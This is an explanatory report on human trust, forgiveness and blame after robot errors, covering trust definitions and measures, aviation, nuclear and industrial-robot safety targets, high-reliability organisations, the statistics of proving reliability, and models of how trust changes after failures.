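# How People Respond to Robot Errors in High-Reliability Settings

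## Robot errors, trust, forgiveness and blame: what the terms mean and how they are measured

When a robot fails, the people working beside it have to decide how to go on. Researchers in human-robot interaction study that decision. Much of their vocabulary comes from older research on autopilots, industrial control systems and trust between colleagues.

A robot arm on an assembly line takes metal parts from a worker and places them in a fixture. It drops one beside her foot. She is already holding the next part and must decide whether to give it to the arm.

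When a robot arm drops a part that a worker has handed it, she may respond in several ways that studies often merge. Reported trust is the trust a person says she has in the robot. Asked by a researcher, the worker might rate hers 4 out of 10 when she would have said 8 that morning. Reliance is what a person does in following, using or delegating to a robot, whatever trust she reports. The worker might hand the arm the next part despite her low rating. Forgiveness is a return of trust, reliance or goodwill after an error that the person knows about and does not deny. An hour later, the worker may be working with the arm just as before, though she remembers the drop. Blame is a judgment that a particular party is at fault for an outcome. She might blame the arm, the technician who serviced its gripper, the firm that bought it, or herself for passing the part at an odd angle.

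These responses can easily diverge. She can hand the part to the arm while trusting it very little, because the line is moving and the part is too heavy for her to place. She can blame only the technician and still refuse to use the arm, since a badly serviced gripper will drop things no matter who is at fault. Forgiveness is the hardest to identify. If her trust stays steady because she never noticed the drop, she hasn't forgiven anything. If she raises her estimate of the arm after it places fifty parts without trouble, she may only have learned more about it. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, call people "forgiving" based on such estimates, without defining the word.

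### Kinds of error

A robot error is an action or omission by a robot that fails to do what its task required, whatever the technical cause. Engineers often make finer distinctions. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, use "failure" for behaviour that departs from the normal or correct, "error" for the internal state that leads to it, and "fault" for whatever put the system into that state. If a robot drops a part because a worn sensor made its controller misjudge grip force, the drop, which is all the worker sees, is the failure, the wrong estimate is the error, and the worn sensor is the fault. Giuliani, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions*, instead define an error as a wrong action that comes from lack of knowledge, and a mistake as an action that turns out to be wrong.

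The psychologist James Reason devised a widely cited scheme that classifies human errors by whether a person went wrong in carrying out a plan, remembering it or forming it. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives employers the same categories, and Violette and colleagues applied them to a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic bottle in the bin.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Human example from HSE | Robot arm in Violette and colleagues |
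|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A right plan, badly executed | Pressing the wrong button | The gripper fails to open and pushes the bottle |
| Lapse | A right plan, lost midway | Forgetting a step in a procedure | The arm moves towards the bottle, then freezes |
| Mistake | A wrong plan, carried out | Falling back on a remembered rule that does not fit | The arm puts a reusable thermos in the bin instead |

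The analogy with human error is loose in places. A human lapse is a failure of memory or attention. A frozen robot arm looks like a lapse, but the cause could be a loose cable or software that found no safe path, and observers cannot tell which. HSE warns that even a human error can be hard to place in a single category.

Slips, lapses and mistakes are all errors of competence, but a robot can also endanger someone while working as designed. Safety specialists distinguish human errors from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. The nearest robotic counterpart to a violation is a choice that puts a person at risk. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, compared errors with such choices in a simulated military mission. Participants followed a human or robotic partner who led the way and warned of danger. After the participants ran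 into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had taken the fastest route despite the risk.

A robot has no intentions of its own, as Kox and colleagues point out, so a choice like this reflects its developers' priorities. If the assembly arm swings close to the worker's head because its engineers weighted speed above distance, it is neither malfunctioning nor acting out of malice.

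### What trust consists of

The dominant definition of trust comes from a 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, in which Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in "a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Trust requires both conditions. A worker would not need to trust a robot arm if she knew for certain that it would grip the next part, or if a dropped part had no consequences for her.

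According to Lee and See, beliefs about the arm (it drops a part now and then) shape this attitude (she is uneasy about it), and the attitude shapes an intention (to pass it only light parts). The intention then leads her to rely on the arm to that extent, if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent reliance. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may be so confident of doing the job herself that she doesn't use it.

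In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust between people in organisations as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They argue that people can cooperate without trust. For example, an employee may work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal. Similarly, a worker who passes parts to a robot arm behind a safety screen may cooperate because the screen protects her, in which case her behaviour doesn't show whether she trusts the arm.

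Mayer and colleagues also divided trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, a division researchers now commonly use. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so the worker might trust the arm with steel brackets but not with glass. Benevolence is how much she believes the other party wants to do her good, apart from any profit to itself. Integrity is adherence to principles she finds acceptable. A dropped part counts against the arm's ability, while the swing past her head counts against its benevolence. The swing may also count against its integrity if she thinks anything that moves on a factory floor should keep its distance from people.

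It is unclear whether a machine can have benevolence or integrity. Lee and See match the human terms to three properties of automation. Ability becomes performance, or what the automation does. Integrity becomes process, or how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, or why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. Kox and colleagues accept that intent is a debatable idea for robots, but keep the human terms because robots are gaining authority to make decisions in complex social settings. These terms are easier to use with participants, though they also make it easier to forget that any goodwill belongs to the people who made the robot.

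### Measures and what they miss

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sort measures of trust into self-report, behavioural and physiological. Most studies use self-report, according to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, and many of the questionnaires mix trust as an attitude with trust as an intention. In the version of the Muir questionnaire in *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), participants rate how predictable their robot teammate is, how far they can count on it and how much they trust it overall.

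Other trust scales measure different things. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) uses two: participants estimate what percentage of the time the robot was reliable on one, and report whether the way it moved made them uneasy on the other. The worker could give the arm 95% on the first and still flinch whenever it moves. Many researchers write their own questions. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a systematic review, counts custom questions in about a quarter of its studies and validated scales in about a fifth. Robotics has no shared definition of trust, and Haring (2023), in *On Robot Acceptance and Trust*, argues that this makes experiments hard to compare. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* lists recall bias and an imperfect match with actual reliance among the weaknesses of questionnaires.

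Instead of asking about trust, a researcher can count how often a participant follows a robot, overrides it, or changes an answer after it disagrees. But two people can rely on the same robot even if only one of them thinks highly of it. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* notes that workload, risk and surroundings also affect reliance. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* credits Schmitt and colleagues with the term "trust reliance paradox" for gaps between stated trust and behaviour.

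Letting the robot do the next task is a more demanding test of trust, because the result affects the participant. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) had participants play a hospital worker who counts medicines while robots carry them to patients. Before each delivery, participants chose whether to send the robot alone or steer it by hand, and after each trial they rated their trust from 1 to 10. They earned 50 points for a successful solo delivery, lost 100 for a failed one, and earned 30 for steering by hand.

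If the robot succeeds with probability *p*, sending it alone earns an average of 50*p* − 100(1 − *p*) points, which beats the 30 points for steering only when *p* is above about 0.87. The researchers set *p* at 0.75, so a participant who knew the robot's exact reliability and cared only about delivery points should have steered every time. Participants who sent it alone may have overestimated it or may just have disliked steering, and we can't tell which from the choice alone. Each trial also used a robot with a new name, so handing over a delivery after a failure meant trusting the fleet, which is not quite the same as forgiving the robot that failed.

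Bets give participants a financial stake in their answers. Violette and colleagues gave each participant 10 dollars and had them bet 2 dollars at a time on either the robot's next attempt or a fair coin. Someone who thinks the robot will succeed with probability *p* expects to lose 2(1 − *p*) dollars by betting on the robot and 1 dollar by betting on the coin, so betting on the robot implies a *p* of at least one half. Participants also rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

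The researchers describe this measure as strictly objective, which seems too strong. The money depends only on which side participants bet on, and not on their confidence rating. Someone who believes the robot works 60% of the time should place the same bet as someone who believes it works 99.99% of the time. The researchers also worry that participants may be betting on what the experimenter will count as a success. They call the result perceived reliability rather than trust, because they can study it without making anyone vulnerable or treating the robot as a person.

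Some researchers record heart rate, skin conductance, eye movements or brain activity, hoping to detect differences that ratings and choices do not show. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) cautions that these signals are hard to interpret because bodily states relate to trust in complicated ways. A clang of metal on concrete will raise the worker's pulse even if her opinion of the arm has not changed.

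Researchers need to ask about blame separately, with answer options that include more than the robot. To measure forgiveness, they need to measure trust before the error, just after it, and again later. Without the first two measurements, they can't tell whether trust recovered or never fell.

### Calibrated trust and overtrust

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the robot is in a given situation. Suppose the arm places parts correctly 90% of the time. A worker who expects about ten drops in the next hundred parts has calibrated trust. She trusts the arm too much if she expects one drop and too little if she expects forty. Lee and See link too much trust to misuse of automation and too little to disuse. Their examples include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene, and paper-mill operators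 who rejected automated controllers. They use "overtrust" for the attitude. The behaviour matters more for safety, and overtrust in the behavioural sense means relying on a robot more than its reliability warrants.

A worker's trust can match a robot's average reliability and still be too high for some tasks. Suppose a robot arm succeeds with 99% of dry parts and 54% of oily ones, and one part in five is oily. The arm then succeeds 90% of the time overall. A worker who expects 90% on every part is well calibrated over the shift but badly overtrusts the arm each time she passes it an oily part. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, because it doesn't vary with the function and the moment as the robot's capability does.

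Whether a person should rely on the arm depends on the consequences of failure as well as on how reliable it is. Under the delivery experiment's scoring rule, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time earns an average of 35 points per attempt, compared with 30 for steering by hand, so handing over is right by a small margin. If a failure lost 200 points instead of 100, the robot would average only 25, and the same person should steer by hand even though her belief about its reliability was still accurate.

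A short time beside the arm is also a poor basis for her belief about its reliability. If errors are independent, an arm that drops 10% of parts will still handle ten parts without dropping any about 35% of the time.

High-reliability organisations run hazardous technology, such as nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, with very few accidents. Their standard permits dangerous failures so rarely that a worker could spend a career beside a robot without seeing enough failures to judge whether it meets that standard. Her trust in the robot can therefore recover for good reasons while the robot remains far below the standard.

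Researchers study how people respond to robot errors in simulated emergencies and in laboratory experiments where robots fail at planned moments. To study blame and tolerance for error, they also use surveys, hypothetical accidents and games involving money. Some of the most useful evidence comes from the records of systems already in service.

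## What high-reliability industries demand, in practice and in numbers

The best-known safety target, from civil aviation, is that a failure that would probably destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The figure applies to each such failure, though people sometimes mistake it for a permitted crash rate or the reliability of a whole aeroplane.

### Aircraft and reactors

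*System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe enough to certify. Manufacturers list the ways the systems could fail and grade each "failure condition" by its effects. The worse the effects, the rarer the condition must be. A major failure condition, such as one that significantly adds to the crew's workload, may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a hazardous condition, which could kill or seriously injure a few people, and once in a billion hours for a catastrophic one, which would cause multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft.

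The billion-hour limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, and an aircraft has many. The limit is also for a predicted average. The manufacturer estimates how many times the condition will occur over the lives of all aircraft of that type, then divides by the hours they will fly. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would fly 90 million hours in all, and a condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring at least once.

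The figure dates from the certification of Concorde and rests on some rough guesses. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that design faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, and wanted to keep accidents from such faults below one in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that it had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one in a billion flight hours. If a hundred conditions were all at their limit, the imaginary fleet above would suffer about nine catastrophes in 30 years. The FAA says its values are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them because aircraft designed this way, with the other safeguards it requires, have been acceptably safe in service.

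The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a guideline of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to a reactor's core. A hundred reactors that exactly met it would average one damaged core a century. The NRC treats substantial core damage as a severe accident even if it does not seriously affect anyone outside the plant. A separate guideline for a large early release of radioactive material is ten times stricter.

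One in 10,000 reactor-years is about one in 88 million hours. That is a higher rate than the aviation limit, but it covers every route to core damage that the plant's risk analysis includes, whereas the aviation limit covers one failure condition. According to the NRC (1997), an advisory committee proposed the reactor figure in 1987 as a subsidiary objective, after the commission had published its safety goals.

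The NRC uses the figure mainly to judge changes to existing plants. It will consider a change that raises the yearly risk of core damage by less than one in a million without asking for the plant's total risk. If the increase is between one in a million and one in 100,000, the owner must show that the total is below one in 10,000. The NRC would not normally consider larger increases. It calls these boundaries indicative because the risk models are approximate and incomplete. For example, they cannot explicitly account for how the performance of the organisation running the plant affects the risk.

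### Safety functions and factory robots

Many targets for factory equipment are based on IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It covers safety functions, which are actions a machine takes to protect people, such as stopping an arm when someone walks through a light beam. Each function has a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. According to Pepperl+Fuchs, a sensor manufacturer, the level limits the chance that a function fails when needed if it is needed no more than once a year, and limits dangerous failures per hour if it is needed more often.

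| Level | Chance of failing when needed (rarely used functions) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequently used functions) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

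The hourly figure covers the entire safety system, as Schneider Electric explains in an equipment manual. For the light beam, that means everything from the sensor to the brakes. The figure counts only failures that leave people unprotected. Stopping the arm when nobody is there interrupts production but doesn't change the figure.

ISO's *Robotics* (2025) is the first part of ISO 10218, the current safety standard for industrial robots. It covers workplaces closed to the public, where the operators are working adults. ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" because it considers only a whole application to be collaborative. For example, an arm that moves gently can still injure someone if it is holding a knife.

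The 2011 edition required the robot's safety functions to reach SIL 2, or the equivalent performance level d, with a design that still worked after one hardware fault. According to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), manufacturers may now use a simpler design instead if dangerous failures occur less than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, or about once in 2.3 million hours. Someone who works beside such a robot for 80,000 hours, roughly a forty-year career, would have at most about a 3.5% chance of being there when a given safety function failed dangerously. The failure would harm her only if she needed the function before someone repaired it.

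ISO allows safety functions to fail more often in robots that can do less harm, a principle also used in aviation. A Class I robot has moving parts of 10 kg or less, a top speed of 250 millimetres per second and a maximum force of 50 newtons. Researchers at the University of Mainz found that 50 newtons is below the pain threshold for every body part they studied. A Class I robot's safety functions need only reach SIL 1 or performance level b, which allows up to about one failure in 100,000 hours.

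The second part of ISO 10218 covers the installed robot, together with its tool and task. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists some of the default levels. A protective stop, which the machine triggers when it detects a person, should reach SIL 2. An emergency stop, which a person triggers, need only reach SIL 1, presumably because it is a backup. Designers may depart from the defaults if they carry out a fuller risk assessment. Where the design allows the robot to touch people, ISO also limits the force and pressure of the contact. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave both parts legal weight in September 2026 by listing them, so machinery that follows them is presumed to meet the EU safety requirements they cover. The listing lapses in January 2027, when a new regulation replaces the present machinery directive.

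None of these rules sets a general limit on how often a robot may get its job wrong. An arm that drops one part in ten may comply fully if the parts are light and fall into a tray. If a falling part could crush a foot, the installer may also have to treat holding the load as a safety function. Ferraro and colleagues give an example of a gripper with a load-holding function at performance level d.

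### Organisations that expect errors

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable. In a sufficiently complex system, small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw. If its parts are also tightly linked, the trouble spreads before operators understand it. Extra safety devices may not help much, since they add more parts that can interact.

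Perrow's book prompted a group of researchers, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, to study organisations that seemed to cope with the risks it described. They studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid, as Dietterich recounts in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld described five attributes that such high-reliability organisations share.

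In an organisation of this kind, staff would report and study a dropped part even if it missed the worker's foot, because they assume that the system can fail in ways they have not yet seen (preoccupation with failure). They would ask people with different expertise for competing explanations before concluding that a worn gripper was the cause (reluctance to simplify). Someone would watch the whole line closely enough to notice that the drops come after cleaning (sensitivity to operations). The crew would have practised improvising when equipment fails (commitment to resilience). The worker could halt the line herself, whatever her rank. Weick and colleagues called this under-specification of structures, though researchers now usually call it deference to expertise.

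High-reliability organisations expect small errors and try to catch them early. They keep accidents, rather than errors, near zero. According to Dietterich, they take a long spell without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.

This makes error counts hard to interpret. Timothy Vogus, a management researcher who studies hospitals, argues that more reports of errors and near misses indicate a safer culture (Vogus, Lee and Mossburg, 2025, *In Conversation with Timothy Vogus about High Reliability Organization (HRO) Principles*). If reported drops double in the month after a factory installs a robot, the robot may be dropping more or the staff may be reporting more of its drops. A manager who punishes staff for reporting drops could lower the count without preventing any.

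Dietterich describes a system that an organisation might use safely despite its high error rate. At 15 public events, police in South Wales used face recognition to find 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants. The system also produced 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. Dietterich thinks the police could still achieve high reliability if, among other precautions, a person checked every alarm. An officer wearing a camera with the same software, facing someone who may be armed, would have no time to check. Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable.

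The evidence that the five attributes cause good safety records is weaker than their popularity suggests. Early researchers chose organisations that were already reliable, and Vogus points out that it was unclear how they had become so. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether less reliable organisations had the same attributes. Later work in hospitals has linked the attributes to fewer medication errors and patient falls, but Vogus says the field still lacks a proven method for making an unreliable organisation reliable.

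The gains can also be lost. Vogus describes a children's intensive care unit that became highly reliable under a new leader, who had staff defer to respiratory therapists about breathing even when a doctor outranked them. After the leader left, the unit returned to its old practices and level of performance.

Perrow claimed that accidents in complex systems are inevitable, not that they are frequent, so even a thousand years without one at a plant would not refute him. Likewise, a single accident does not show that the five attributes are useless, since they may have prevented others. The disagreement matters most when even one accident would be intolerable. If Perrow is right, better habits can't make such a system acceptable, and the choice is whether to build it at all. The NRC partly concedes his point by setting its guideline at one in 10,000 rather than zero.

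### What a clean record can prove

If a robot fails each task independently with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same rule works for failures per hour if *n* is the number of failure-free hours.

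A worker who has watched an arm place twenty parts without a drop can therefore rule out drop rates above about 15%. (The exact figure is 14%, since the approximation is slightly too high for small *n*.)

Twenty tasks are enough to spot a robot that fails often. The robots in the hospital-delivery experiment failed one time in four, and a robot with that failure rate would complete twenty tasks without a failure only about 0.3% of the time. So people can learn a lot from experience about the robots in some experiments, but almost nothing about whether a robot meets an industrial safety target.

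A manufacturer would need three billion failure-free hours to show by testing alone that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to accumulate them. One failure during testing would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the worker's twenty tasks took an hour, her upper bound is three failures per hour, which is three billion times the aviation limit.

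The robot limit is less extreme, but still far beyond what one person could verify from experience. After 80,000 hours without a failure, the worker could rule out rates above about one in 27,000 hours, but ISO's limit is about 85 times stricter. A manufacturer with 1,000 identical robots running day and night could collect the 6.8 million hours needed in a little over nine months.

Those hours would count only if failures were visible. A protective stop can break without any sign until somebody steps in front of the arm. If nobody did so during the worker's twenty tasks, she has learned nothing about whether the stop works.

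The calculation also holds only if future conditions resemble past ones. A worker who has watched the arm handle twenty dry parts has little evidence about how it will handle oily ones, and a software update may introduce new faults. She may still have good reasons for confidence beyond her own observations, such as knowing that the arm passed an inspection.

Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached a similar conclusion about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that standard statistical methods would require an impractical amount of testing. Models that extrapolate from how a program improves as engineers fix its bugs did not solve this problem. Littlewood likewise concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that scientific evidence can support only relatively modest claims of reliability.

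### Redundancy, analysis and monitoring

Engineers partly overcome the limits of testing by combining components they can test. Suppose two independent control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, and an aircraft is lost only if both fail during the same one-hour flight. The chance of both failing is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in 10 billion. Showing that one channel meets its target takes only 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 units could complete in about four months.

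The multiplication works only if the channels fail independently. If one failure in a hundred comes from a cause that disables both channels, such as a flood or a shared software bug, the chance of losing both rises to about one in 10 million. That is a thousand times worse than the first calculation and a hundred times worse than the aviation limit. Butler and Finelli found it problematic to assume that even separately written versions of the software would fail independently. A shared bug that appears once in a billion hours is as hard to find by testing as any other failure that rare.

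With narrow exceptions, the FAA does not accept a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. It counts several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. Engineers therefore look for shared power supplies, neighbouring cables and maintenance errors that could disable two systems at once. The FAA accepts that nobody can test complex systems exhaustively, so it relies on disciplined checking of their requirements, design and code, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. The NRC similarly asks plant owners to preserve redundancy and defences against common causes of failure, and doesn't accept a favourable risk estimate as a substitute for them.

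Monitoring deals with failures that stay hidden. A failed backup does no harm until the main system fails, so the risk depends on how long the backup can stay broken without anyone noticing. The FAA accepts a limit of one in 1,000 for the backup's failure rate multiplied by the time between checks. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours. Similarly, testing a robot arm's protective stop every morning limits how long people can work beside the arm while the stop is broken.

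Some of these defences depend on people, but the FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on errors by pilots or maintenance staff. If a manufacturer relies on the crew to deal with a failure, it has to verify that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time.

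## Theories of how trust should change after an error

Some theories treat a worker's trust in a robot arm as an estimate of its reliability, which she revises when the arm drops a part after placing parts well all morning. Others hold that her reaction also depends on what she expected of a machine, whether she treats the arm as a colleague, and what she thinks caused the drop. Nearly all of these theories predict that her trust will fall, so experimenters have to distinguish them by finer details, such as whether a second error reduces trust as much as the first.

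### Learning from outcomes

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a running tally of a robot's successes and failures. Each success adds to *a*, the points in the robot's favour, and each failure adds to *b*, the points against it. Trust is *a*/(*a* + *b*), the mean of a Beta distribution, which is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. The amount added varies from person to person, and a failure may add more than a success. The starting values of *a* and *b* represent the worker's opinion of such robots before using this one.

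Suppose *a* is 8 and *b* is 2, so trust is 0.80, and each success adds 1 to *a*. If a failure adds 1 to *b*, a dropped part lowers trust to 8/11, or 0.73, and four successes bring it back to 12/15, or 0.80. If a failure adds 4 to *b*, trust falls to 8/14, or 0.57, and sixteen successes are needed to bring it back to 24/30, or 0.80.

Trust returns to its earlier level (*a*/*b*) × (failure weight ÷ success weight) successes after a failure. People who trust the arm more therefore take longer to recover. If both weights are 1, a worker whose trust is 0.999 needs 999 successes to make up for one failure. With longer experience, trust falls less after a failure, but recovering from a given level of trust takes just as many successes. If *a* is 80 and *b* is 20, one failure lowers trust only from 0.80 to 0.79, but the worker still needs four successes to get back to 0.80.

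Experimenters often find that a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. This can happen even if people give failures and successes equal weight. In the example, equal weights would raise trust from 0.80 to 0.82 after a success and lower it to 0.73 after a failure, a change about four times as large. The failure changes her trust more because she thought it was less likely.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* bases its model on three regularities: trust depends on its previous level, failures usually affect it more than successes do, and it stabilizes with experience. If a robot succeeds with a constant probability *r*, trust settles at *rs*/(*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*), where *s* and *f* are the weights of a success and a failure. If the weights are equal, this value is *r*, so trust is calibrated to the robot's reliability. If failures weigh four times as much, trust in a robot arm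 that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.69, and more experience does not correct it.

The model also predicts that later errors do less damage. The worker whose trust fell to 0.57 and recovered would fall only to 0.71 after another failure of the same weight, because her tally is now longer. The order of events doesn't affect her final trust, so an error on her first day counts as much as one yesterday. It seems doubtful that people's trust works this way.

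Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people in a simulated surveillance mission. In each of 100 rounds, participants steered four drones while a detector flagged possible threats, then rated their trust. The researchers fitted the model to each person's first ten ratings and updated it with every tenth rating after that. Its predictions had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang had restricted them to the robot's record of successes and failures, leaving out behaviour such as interventions. When the new model received only every 25th rating, its error rose to 0.085. Some of its accuracy therefore comes from people's own recent ratings, and it would be useful to compare it with simply repeating each person's last rating.

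*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) repeated the exercise with 130 people and a less accurate detector, which was right 62% to 70% of the time. The paper sorted participants into three groups by how much they trusted the detector and how well the model fitted them.

| Group | People | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure | Model's typical error |
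|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 0.057 |
| Disbelievers, whose trust stayed low | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 0.064 |
| Oscillators, whose trust swung widely | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.243 |

Failures weighed more than successes on average (2.57 against 1.64) because of the disbelievers, who made up about a fifth of the sample. The majority gave successes slightly more weight. Guo and Yang had found that failures weighed more for most of their participants, so this may depend on the detector or the people. The same three groups appeared in Guo and Yang's data and in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022). The model doesn't describe the oscillators.

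It also gives all of a robot's failures the same weight, but Violette and colleagues found that fumbling a grip lowered perceived reliability more than smoothly placing the wrong object in a bin.

A rival model from Mangalindan and colleagues allows only two levels of trust, high and low. From a hospital-delivery experiment with only 16 participants, they estimated that a successful delivery had a 21% chance of moving a participant from low to high trust, so recovery would take about five successes on average. Once someone has recovered, earlier failures have no further effect, so a tenth failure does as much damage as the first, unlike in the tally model.

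### Expecting machines to be perfect

Expectancy violation theory holds that people react more strongly to a bad event the further it departs from what they expected. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) applies the theory to robots that fail repeatedly. If people expect machines to be perfect, a robot's first error should reduce trust more than the same error by a human colleague, and later errors should reduce it less as expectations fall. Psychologists call the expectation that machines will be perfect the perfect automation schema. They measure it with a questionnaire on how much people expect near-perfect performance and how strongly they believe that a machine either works or is useless.

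The tally model also predicts that unexpected failures lower trust more, so the two theories are hard to distinguish on this point. If a worker starts with *a* at 9.9 and *b* at 0.1, one failure of weight 1 lowers her trust from 0.99 to 0.90. Her trust falls further than that of the worker who went from 0.80 to 0.73, but she still trusts the arm more. A strong version of expectancy violation predicts that she would end up trusting it less than someone who had expected occasional drops.

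Chung and Yang's data give the strong version little support. They measured the schema before the task, and expectations of near-perfection averaged 1.88 out of 5 among the Bayesian decision makers. The disbelievers scored lowest, at 1.55, so lasting distrust was associated with low initial expectations rather than with disappointed high ones. The oscillators scored highest, at 2.14, which fits the theory better, but there were only 14 of them.

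The best-known evidence that people judge machines' errors more harshly than human errors comes from a study of statistical forecasts. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play an admissions officer and predict how MBA students would rank among their classmates. Some participants first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts along with the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves, and others did both or neither. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

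People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing their own errors did not make them significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts, although those errors were larger than the model's. The same pattern held when the alternative to the model was another person's forecasts. In a different task, seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it, even though human errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

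People who watched the model make forecasts were partly justified in losing confidence in it. Those who had seen no forecasts thought the model would come within five percentiles of the right answer 47% of the time, while those who had watched only the model guessed 28%. Based on the bonuses the model would have earned, the true figure was about 18%, so watching it made people's beliefs more accurate. Even people who had seen both sets of forecasts thought the model was more likely to be close than the human, and they were right, since people's own forecasts came that close only about 14% of the time. Yet most people who had seen the model perform made the mistake of betting on the human.

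Inexperienced participants in another of the studies expected too much of both the model and people. They thought the model would get 61% of its answers exactly right and people would get 33%, but the actual figures were 12% and 4%. Dietvorst and colleagues considered whether people choose human forecasters because they hope for a perfect answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants thought the model was more likely to give one, and seeing it err put off even those who thought it more likely than themselves to be perfect.

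Later work limits this finding. In *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, Lin reports the opposite pattern in 221,000 insulin-dosing decisions. Patients used an algorithm less after it made a mistake, but the drop was smaller than the increase after their own mistakes. A laboratory experiment suggested that repetition explains the difference, since people favoured humans in one-off choices and the algorithm in repeated ones. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study made a single choice that bound them for ten forecasts. A worker beside a robot arm decides whether to rely on it with every part, so her situation is closer to that of the insulin patients.

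People may also object to blatant mistakes, whoever makes them. In four experiments reported in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found that mistakes even a novice could spot did more harm than equally large ones that were harder to notice. A robot dropping a part would be a mistake of the first kind. After a blatant mistake, participants avoided another person much as they avoided an algorithm.

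Control also affects people's willingness to use an imperfect algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, participants were considerably more willing to use one if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

### Treating the robot as a partner

Social-response theories hold that people treat robots using habits they learned from dealing with other people. If so, a worker will react to a robot arm's apparent intentions and manners as well as its performance. She may lose more trust in the arm if it swings past her head than if it drops a part, even if neither hurts her.

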